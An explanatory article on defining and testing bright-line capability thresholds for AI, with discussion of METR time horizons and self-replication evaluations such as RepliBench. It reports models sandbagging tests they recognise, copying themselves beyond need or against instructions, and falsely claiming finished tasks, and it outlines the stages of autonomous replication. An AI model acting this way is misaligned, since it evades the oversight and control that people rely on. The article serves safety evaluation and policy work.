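# Bright-line capability thresholds for AI: how they could be defined, tested and verified

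## What a bright-line capability threshold is

A bright-line capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated consequence, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to further training. Lawyers use "bright line" for a limit so exact that different assessors, given the same facts, agree on whether someone has crossed it. Thresholds became a serious part of AI policy in May 2024, when 16 AI developers promised at a summit in Seoul to set out the points at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Few of the thresholds companies have published since are bright lines in the legal sense. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the definitions as largely qualitative, capability-based or both.

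A bright line must be exact, but the consequence of crossing it may be as mild as a second round of tests. People use "red line" for a limit that nobody may ever cross, as in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, and such a limit can be vague.

### Rules and standards

Suppose a government wants to stop companies from building AI that could act dangerously on its own. It could set a bright-line threshold, such as "no further training once a model completes task set T in at least half of its attempts", where T is a fixed list of jobs such as setting up a working copy of itself on a rented server. Signatories could check whether a model has crossed the threshold by running it on T and counting its successes. A ban on "dangerously autonomous AI" would be easy to agree to, but signatories could argue indefinitely about whether a particular model breaches it.

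In legal terms, the ban on dangerous autonomy is a standard and the task-set rule is a rule. According to the legal economist Louis Kaplow, the difference is that a rule gets its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a judge or regulator looks at what somebody did. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of water pollution. A law can list the substances that nobody may release, or it can forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave the courts to decide which substances are hazardous. The distinction is one of degree. If everyone knew that the regulator would judge "dangerously autonomous" by running T, the vague ban would work almost like the rule.

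Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write than standards do, and less to apply. Before the rule can be used, somebody has to decide which jobs belong in T, build them, keep the answers out of the models' training data and defend the figure of one half. The vague ban is quick to draft but needs an expert inquiry for every model. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a command when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. For AI this second effect probably matters more than the saving on inquiries, because there are few frontier developers, so a rule would replace few inquiries, and because an inquiry held after an irreversible event is little use.

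A bright-line rule can misclassify models. One model might complete 60% of T because the tasks resemble exercises it trained on, but fail in the real world. Another might score only 40% because of a clumsy test setup, but perform well once someone gives it better tools. The rule stops the first model, which is harmless, and allows the second, which is harmful. A judge applying a standard could in principle consider everything about both models, but Kaplow warns against assuming that judges would, because they have limited time. He also points out that a rule can be as detailed as its drafters choose. A longer and better T would therefore reduce misclassification, but it would take more work to draft.

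### What such a rule would measure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It consists of a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and code, and adjusts the weights each time to reduce the error. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers. The developer then has it attempt many problems and reinforces the attempts that human raters or automatic checkers score well. Someone can also run the model as an agent, using a program that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back in, and repeats this until the job is done or the budget runs out.

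A capability evaluation is a set of tasks and scoring rules for estimating what a model can do. The tasks might be exam questions or a job on a real computer that takes an agent hours. The score depends on much more than the model's weights. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to capabilities, points out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompting, extra training or access to more tools. Testers therefore have to work to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model can also seem to have an ability when it is only reproducing memorised solutions. A threshold such as "half of its attempts" is therefore not exact unless it also specifies the test conditions.

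### Limits on things other than capability

Capability is what a system can do when someone tries to get it to, or when the system itself tries. Limits on AI can also apply to several other things, and it is easy to confuse them.

- Use, or what people may do with a system. The EU's AI Act restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance.
- Behaviour, or what a system may do, whoever asks. One example in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* is that an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request.
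- Propensity, or what a system tends to do when nobody is steering it that way. An invented example would be a ban on releasing any model that lies to its testers, unprompted, in more than one trial in a thousand.
- Risk, or the probability and size of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.
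- Compute, or the number of calculations that went into training. The AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations.

The same worry can fall under more than one of these. The World Economic Forum lists "no self-replication" as a limit on behaviour, and by the time a system breaches it, a copy is already running somewhere. A capability threshold would apply earlier, once tests showed that the model could copy itself, even if it had never shown any tendency to do so. This is its main advantage but also its main drawback, because it would hold back some models that would never have done any harm.

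An alternative to limiting capability is to limit risk directly, as aviation does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, which is what people care about. Capability is harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder still. A risk threshold might state that the likelihood of criminals using a system to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper considers this kind of limit better in principle because it concerns harm itself. It also lets a company use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and bioweapons, so that it does not accidentally tolerate far more of one danger than of the other. Capability alone leaves out how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and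 how well society has prepared.

Risk thresholds are hard to apply because the risks of frontier AI are hard to estimate. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, notes that aviation regulators have empirical data and well-understood failure modes, and that nobody has the equivalent for frontier AI. Koessler and her co-authors add that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out the capabilities at which a model would exceed it, and relying mainly on those capabilities when deciding whether to go ahead. This method still depends on the risk estimates they call highly unreliable, but the estimates can at least be made before a finished model is waiting for release. Capability thresholds have become the most common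 kind in companies' safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum defends them as a compromise between what is measurable and what matters.

### The parts of a complete threshold

For two strangers to apply a capability threshold and reach the same answer, it needs six parts:

1. the capability, meaning the feared ability in plain words;
2. the measure, meaning the tasks and how to score them;
3. the cut-off, meaning the score that counts as crossing (how anyone calculates it is a separate matter);
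4. the test conditions, including the version of the model, its tools, its computing budget and how hard the testers must try;
5. the person or body that decides whether the model has crossed;
6. the consequence, including when it starts and what would end it.

The task-set rule above is incomplete, even though it looks fairly exact. It specifies a measure, a cut-off and a consequence, but not the test conditions or who decides whether a system has reached the cut-off.

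The question of who decides is easy to overlook and may be the most contentious part of a threshold. In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattack skills. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, but called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it. Wording the threshold more exactly would not have met that objection, which was about who made the decisions.

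The policy of Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, is an example of a threshold with parts missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two triggers from it. The first is based on benchmarks. If Magic's systems exceed set scores on listed public and private tests, the engineers must tell the leadership and the board immediately, and if the company has not by then developed adequate evaluations for dangerous capabilities, it will halt development until they are ready. This is fairly close to a bright line, apart from the word "adequate". The second trigger is based on the danger itself. If the risk "passes a 'red-line'", Magic will adopt safety measures, which include delaying or pausing development "in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the capability. This clause specifies no measure, cut-off, test conditions or decision-maker,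 and a pause is only one of several possible responses. The reviewers gave the policy 25% on this criterion and asked for an explicit threshold for pausing and an account of what would count as sufficient containment.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if they are not. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper gives an example for chemical, biological and similar weapons. It applies to a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and writes that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. He does not specify how much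 damage counts as catastrophic. The developer may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects this capability next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same text, since the sceptic expects to pay for little beyond the testing. Karnofsky acknowledges that such commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, and that while they remain voluntary, they may bind a company while its rivals move ahead. As a partial remedy, he mentions escape clauses, which let a developer stop complying if a less careful competitor is close to overtaking it. Such a clause needs its own bright line,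 or it will nullify the commitment.

### Why draw a sharp line on a slope?

Ability mostly grows gradually, and no score on T marks a natural border between safe and dangerous. The classic defence of drawing a line anyway comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how adversaries settle on limits. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he asked why nobody had used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Their destructiveness cannot fully explain this, because by about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons could be weaker than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought the taboo on nuclear weapons should not cover the small ones. It still did, and one argument for keeping it that way was that once any nuclear weapon was used in combat, there would be no natural place to stop.

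Schelling had made a similar point about poison gas in *Arms and Influence*, which the blog Isegoria excerpts in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). "No gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and in what circumstances, so each side could guess that the other would settle on it. A solution that stands out in this way is called a focal point. It can be arbitrary and still work, because everyone observes it in the expectation that everyone else will.

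A line also makes it harder for a developer to excuse carrying on. A developer who decides case by case can keep going indefinitely, because each new model will seem only slightly different from the previous one. Once there is a line, the developer has to justify abandoning it to people who know where it was. Schelling recalls the comparison with a recovering alcoholic considering "one little drink".

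Schelling's argument only partly fits capability thresholds. Gas and nuclear weapons differ in kind from other weapons, whereas succeeding in 50% of attempts at T differs only in degree from succeeding in 55%. Schelling thought limits of degree were much weaker, because if ten nuclear weapons are allowed, it is hard to explain why eleven are not. A numerical cut-off can still work because companies and governments can talk to each other. The adversaries Schelling described needed conspicuous landmarks because they were bargaining through their actions in the middle of a war. With ample time and legal resources, he wrote, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. So a 50% cut-off could become a focal point, but probably only after the parties have written it down and signed it. A new AI threshold would also lack the long record that President Johnson could appeal to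 in 1964, when no country had used the bomb for 19 years.

A model that completes 49% of T is nearly as dangerous as one that completes 51%, so the cut-off does not mark the point where danger begins. The same would be true of any other number, as it is of speed limits. Because a score of 49% doesn't show that a model is safe, the cut-off should be well below the level people fear. Karnofsky recommends such a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that the capability is near. Developers would need one anyway, since successive models can jump from well under a line to well over it.

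The objection still has some force where incentives are concerned. If all the consequences take effect at 50%, a developer has an incentive to stop at 49% or to test less thoroughly. Using several thresholds reduces this incentive. In the British nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the usual principle is that operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

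For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The group was divided over regulatory red lines, but almost everyone favoured transparency measures. With so few participants, the proportions are weak evidence of what the field thinks, but they do suggest that some researchers take the risk seriously and still doubt that red lines are a good way to address it.

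Karnofsky has since come to doubt part of it too. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety policy, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he calls it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line". Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was small. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the range between those two points a grey zone, and it may be very wide. A cut-off on test scores can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it leaves doubt about how much crossing matters, and a company facing an expensive pause has good reason to dwell on that doubt.

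## From a feared outcome to a pass-or-fail test

To create a task set like T, somebody has to turn a feared outcome, such as a terrorist making a pathogen or software escaping human control, into a list of tasks with a pass mark. A sensible order is to describe how the harm would happen, identify an ability it requires, choose tasks that need this ability, decide how hard the testers must try, set the pass mark, and then set a lower threshold as an early warning.

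Published thresholds often stop after the second step. When *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls them largely qualitative, its example is the phrase "meaningful uplift", applied to making biological weapons. The phrase names a worry, but no tasks and no pass mark. (This verdict comes from the paper's review of the literature. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper did not vote on it.)

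### From the harm to the ability

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through most of these steps for six dangers. It defines a tripwire as an ability that should trigger costly safeguards. By then, companies had published several thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them.

His first case, taken from his if-then commitment, is a model that guides a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. The novice would therefore need expert advice throughout the project, asking questions and sending pictures so that the model can work out what went wrong. A model that only recites facts about pathogens does not qualify, because textbooks already contain them.

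Karnofsky wants a tripwire to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how a widely available model with this ability would add to the risks society already faces.
- The safeguards are hard to put in place. If a cheap fix would remove the danger, developers can apply it straight away and need no threshold.
- The potential damage is very high, meaning a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
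- The description is exact enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might appear fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes many capabilities. AI that is useful for fraud may not meet it, because early losses could push banks to improve their defences before the total grew very large. Biological weapons easily meet it, given that Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars. Tools for finding software flaws are less clear-cut. Karnofsky cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage, and considers the case for these tools weaker than for some of the other dangers.

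These are rough judgements, and Karnofsky himself said that nobody had yet published an in-depth threat model for any of the six. Requiring a testable description also favours dangers that are easy to test. Karnofsky chose his persuasion tripwire partly because experimenters can measure the cost of changing a vote. He set no separate tripwire for the more alarming possibility that a model might manipulate its developer's own staff.

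### From the ability to the tasks

The ideal experiment for the weapons case would give novices a model, some money and basic equipment, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Novices might attempt the most difficult parts of the work in a laboratory, using a pathogen that does not spread between people. He mentions a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

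His six tripwires and the tests he sketches for them are as follows.

| Tripwire | Sketch of a very hard test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a novice to a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
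| Raising a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the best intelligence services | Mid-level hackers use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster | Specialists use the model, and testers see whether their rate of discovery rises |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Experts design an AI campaign, and a randomised trial compares it with traditional methods |
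| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | The model attempts tasks from researchers' real work, while developers watch for faster overall progress |

Testers also have to agree on how much effort to put into getting a model to perform well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a procedure that a threshold test could follow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose the program that runs it as an agent and fix spurious failures. They then run it on the larger set whose results count. They check that the model had a sufficient computing budget and that it did not pass any task by cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The definition of a threshold could specify the development set, the staff time and the budget per attempt. Two teams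 of testers would then follow the same procedure, though someone might still find a better setup after the model's release.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers mostly run easier tests. Suppose a model must be able to diagnose a failed laboratory procedure to guide a novice to a weapon. Failing a test of that skill rules the danger out, but a model that passes may still lack other skills it needs. To show that a model is dangerous, a test must be so hard that a model could scarcely pass it without the dangerous ability. Even a limit eval doesn't quite meet this standard, because controlled tests differ from real conditions. Karnofsky still recommends acting on a pass, because no practical test would remain that could settle the question.

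A failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, and it may have deliberately underperformed if it recognised the test. The tested skill must also be necessary for the feared outcome. A model with different strengths may be able to reach the same result without a skill that a human adviser would need.

The bigger problem is that easy tests stop being useful as models improve. A model that could not answer questions about weapons was far from the tripwire under almost any interpretation of it. Once models can answer those questions, the result is neither reassuring nor alarming, and somebody has to build a harder test.

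METR has run into this problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but could not get one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks alone could not establish this, and it also drew on the general trend and some information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 that September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, citing one task in particular and information from Anthropic. These judgements may well be right, but they are not rule-out tests,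 and an outsider with the same tasks could not reproduce them.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model fails a task 30 times out of 30. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The testers can therefore exclude only success rates above roughly 10% at 95% confidence. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 attempts. METR runs each task six times, and six failures on a single task would be compatible with a true success rate of 39%, which is one reason to combine results across many tasks.

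Whether a 10% success rate matters depends on the harm. A novice trying to make a pathogen may lose months on every failure, while a program used to break into computers can retry within minutes and may need only one success. If the true success rate is 5%, the chance of at least one success is slightly better than even after 14 independent attempts and about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) after 50. For that kind of harm, a cut-off of 50% success would be much too lenient.

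Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Thirty attempts at one task may therefore repeat the same failure 30 times, and they are weak evidence of how the agent would do on a slightly different task. Several attempts at each of many tasks are better evidence than many attempts at one.

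Chance also makes results near the cut-off uncertain. A model that succeeds in 20 of 50 independent attempts scores 40%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. If the cut-off is 50%, the rule needs to state whether the score or the top of the range must stay below it. Using the top of the range puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can narrow the range by running more attempts. This seems the better choice where the harm is irreversible, although it will stop more harmless models.

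### Where to put the alarm

Drafters can calculate how large a buffer the danger level needs. Suppose a measure becomes dangerous at level D, doubles every d months, and testers check it every t months. A model just under the alarm today could have a successor that scores 2^(t/d) times as high by the next test. For that successor to stay at or below D, the alarm must sit at

D ÷ 2^(t/d).

If the measure doubles every four months and tests are three months apart, the danger level is divided by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, which sets the alarm at about 59% of that level.

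That figure leaves no time to respond to the alarm. If new safeguards take six months to build and development continues meanwhile, the exponent becomes 9/4 and the alarm level drops to 21% of D. A developer who promises to stop training until the safeguards are ready can keep the higher level. More frequent testing also helps, but with a six-month wait, even continuous testing would raise the alarm level to only 35% of D.

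### Time horizon as a measure

The formula needs a measure that can keep growing, so the percentage of tasks passed is unsuitable because it cannot double once it exceeds 50%. METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not describe how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

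*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and 13 models. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person m hours is

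1 ÷ (1 + (m/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When m equals h, the chance is one half. The choice of 50% matters a lot for safety. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would in theory still succeed one time in 20 on tasks of 228 hours.

The error bars are large. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose the danger level were 40 hours and the alarm were set at 24. Opus 4.6 would pass on the central estimate, but the top of its interval is well above the danger level.

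Opus 4.6 also appeared only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a four-month doubling time, the formula allows for growth by a factor of about 1.5 in that time, but the central estimate more than doubled. Some of that increase may be noise, but a developer who has to decide at the time cannot tell how much.

The interval is so wide because the task set contains few very long tasks, and the human times for these are more often guesses. The point at which a strong model would fail half the time therefore lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where the curve rests on few results and choices in the analysis start to matter. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above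 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so a 40-hour threshold would have been unenforceable with that set.

Adding tasks extends the range a test can measure, but it also changes the estimates. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). With tests every three months, this change alone would lower the alarm from 56% of the danger level to 49%. A threshold in hours therefore also has to specify the task set and the method of analysis.

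Outside reanalyses suggest that the trend is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons, however, could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. This is a problem for a threshold because, although the safety margin depends on the doubling time, the threshold is set at a particular time horizon. Allowing for an error of that size would lower the alarm from 59% of the danger level to about 26%.

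Equal multiples of time are not always equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, equal multiples matched equal steps in difficulty fairly well, which is somewhat reassuring for thresholds set in hours or days.

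It is less clear what a long horizon means for real work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and he argues that the gap is growing. Drafters could adjust a threshold for a constant gap, but if the gap grows, a fixed number of hours would correspond to less and less real ability, and the threshold would stop development earlier than intended. The gap is less reassuring for harms such as breaking into a computer, which is rather like a METR task because the attacker knows at once whether it worked.

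METR has since tried to cover messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new round of tests. These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The new tasks probably resemble research more closely than the old ones, but a grade like "borderline above the bar" depends on researchers' judgment, which a bright line was supposed to replace.

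### What experts want from a threshold

Experts are lukewarm about numerical thresholds, perhaps partly because exact measurement is difficult. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford and the OECD, asked 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the most support, with a mean of 1.56. The statement that thresholds should be numerical, or at least ranges of numbers, had a mean of only 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

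These answers are in tension, since outsiders can check a number much more easily than a phrase like "meaningful uplift". The experts may have doubted the available numbers more than the principle of using numbers. They agreed that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), and that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it (1.20). Respondents from the private sector were less worried about the limits of evaluations than everyone else (0.67 against 1.46), which is a little concerning because companies run most of the tests.

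The experts favoured setting capability thresholds by starting from threat models (1.05), as Karnofsky does. They were less keen on studies of how much a model improves people's performance (0.61), although his weapons test is a study of this kind. They also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which the authors took to mean frequently updated. Frequent updates conflict with fixing a line in advance unless the parties specify which parts may change. For example, they could keep the feared ability and the consequence fixed, and let an independent body replace tasks that have become too easy for models.

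The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and its questions may have implied that they are, as its authors acknowledge. Even so, respondents were much less supportive of using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50) than of using them to show when a model needs extra safeguards (1.21). The statement about pausing was also among those that divided respondents most. Support for a pause rose to 0.83 where a company could not put adequate safeguards in place, and to 1.27 where a model had an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable.

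## Autonomous replication and acquisition of resources as a threshold

An AI system replicates autonomously when it obtains computing power and runs working copies of itself without human help. This seems a natural place for a red line because a developer can switch off a system that runs only on the developer's own machines but may be unable to find every copy of one that has spread.

The best-known attempt to define this threshold came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Under its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The clause covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it also applies to automated AI research. The scientists met in Beijing on 10 and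 11 March 2024, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

### Ability or act

The words "be able to" suggest that the clause is about ability, in which case a model that could copy itself would breach it even if it never tried. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a news item from the research organisation FAR.AI, also treats the clause as being about ability and describes a ban on developing systems that can replicate. But the statement's clause on power seeking forbids systems to "take actions", which is about behaviour. Its clause on deception mentions a system's "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines, an odd phrase if having the capability already counts as crossing.

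The signatories may not have intended any of these differences, but an inspector would have to resolve them. If the clause prohibits the ability, a developer has to stop as soon as a test shows that a model can copy itself. If it prohibits only the act, the developer may keep such a model but has to prevent it from copying itself.

A model's ability to replicate can diverge widely from its propensity to do so. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports an experiment in which agents ran an overloaded online service and could add copies of themselves to share the work. Without being told to replicate, Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 copied themselves in all ten of their trials. Qwen made more copies than the job needed every time, and Claude never did. A limit on ability would treat these models alike, even though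 a limit on propensity might stop only Qwen.

Despite Claude's restraint, Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial even when the instructions forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. Under the same instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never copied itself, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90% to 20%. The instructions deliberately conflicted with the task, so the copying is weak evidence of disobedience. The results do show that making too many copies and making copies without permission are separate tendencies, so a rule about propensity would have to specify which one it covers.

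### Approval and assistance

The Beijing clause requires human approval *and* assistance. Taken literally, it puts a model over the line if the model can copy itself with approval but without further help. The signatories may have meant only that a human must agree, but that still leaves open whether the human is the user, the developer or a regulator. The clause also leaves unclear whether a general instruction such as "keep this service running" approves every copy that an agent makes to follow it.

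Assistance is even harder to define. Every copy depends on something that people supplied, if only electricity and a cloud company's servers. If renting a server counts as assistance, almost nothing could breach the clause. But if only hands-on help counts, an agent that starts a second copy of itself when traffic rises is in breach, even though ordinary software has done much the same for years.

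The signatories recognised that the wording was unfinished. They called for methods to operationalise the red lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them, and said developers should have to show, by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross them.

### The stages of replication

A test needs something more definite than "copy itself". Outside a laboratory, a system would usually have to get through five stages:

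1. Money: earn or otherwise obtain enough to pay for computing.
2. Identity: get past the checks that banks and cloud companies use to find out who a customer is.
3. Computing power: rent or gain control of a machine that can run the model.
4. Weights: obtain the model's weights and get a working copy running on that machine.
5. Persistence: keep the copy running when bills fall due, software breaks or somebody tries to shut it down.

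The difficulty of the fourth stage depends mostly on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a closed model's weights stay on its developer's guarded servers, and customers can only send it requests. An agent built on a closed model can copy its own program to a hundred machines, but every copy stops working if the developer refuses its requests.

A model that succeeds at each of five stages 80% of the time could complete all five in anywhere from 0% to 80% of attempts, depending on how its successes overlap. If the stages are independent, the rate is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But they may well not be, because a model that is good at fixing broken software will be good at it in several stages, so successes tend to come together. If the same 80% of attempts succeeded at every stage, the overall rate would be 80%. If each stage failed in a separate 20% of attempts, every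 attempt would fail at some stage, and the overall rate would be 0%.

With two independent tries at each stage, the chance of passing each stage rises to 96% and the overall chance to about 82%. However, a failed attempt may alert somebody, which would prevent further tries. A system that steals computing power can skip the money stage.

Averages can mislead even more. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on each of four stages and 5% of the time on the fifth has an average of 77%, but its chance of getting through all five is only 4%. If the developer fixes that weakness in its next model, the overall chance could jump to 77%. The average would rise much less, so drafters should look at the weakest stage.

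### The first tests and RepliBench

ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran the first widely known tests of this kind on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude (METR, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, 17 March 2023). The team then built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The definition included adaptation, so a program that could copy itself but not adapt to new problems would not have met it.

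The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built the most detailed test, *RepliBench* (2025). It covers four abilities: obtaining weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources (which includes passing identity checks) and persistence. Its 20 families of tasks use simulated versions of outside services where possible. AISI tested seven frontier models in spring 2025. The best model had better than even odds of success on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of nine.

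These odds are for at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would reach them if the attempts were independent. The measure suits a system that can keep trying unnoticed, but it is too lenient where the first failure would expose the system.

The models handled cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to set up lasting copies or to get model weights out past realistic defences. AISI expected later models to find the identity check much easier, because image generation had improved since its tests.

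Models failed some tasks for reasons other than lack of ability. They claimed to have finished tasks without having done anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. A developer could stay below a replication threshold by training a model to refuse, and somebody with access to the weights could later train the refusal away. The test conditions should therefore require a version of the model that attempts the tasks.

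AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 gave results over time for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at replicating and persisting. AI has advanced a great deal since, so these scores are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

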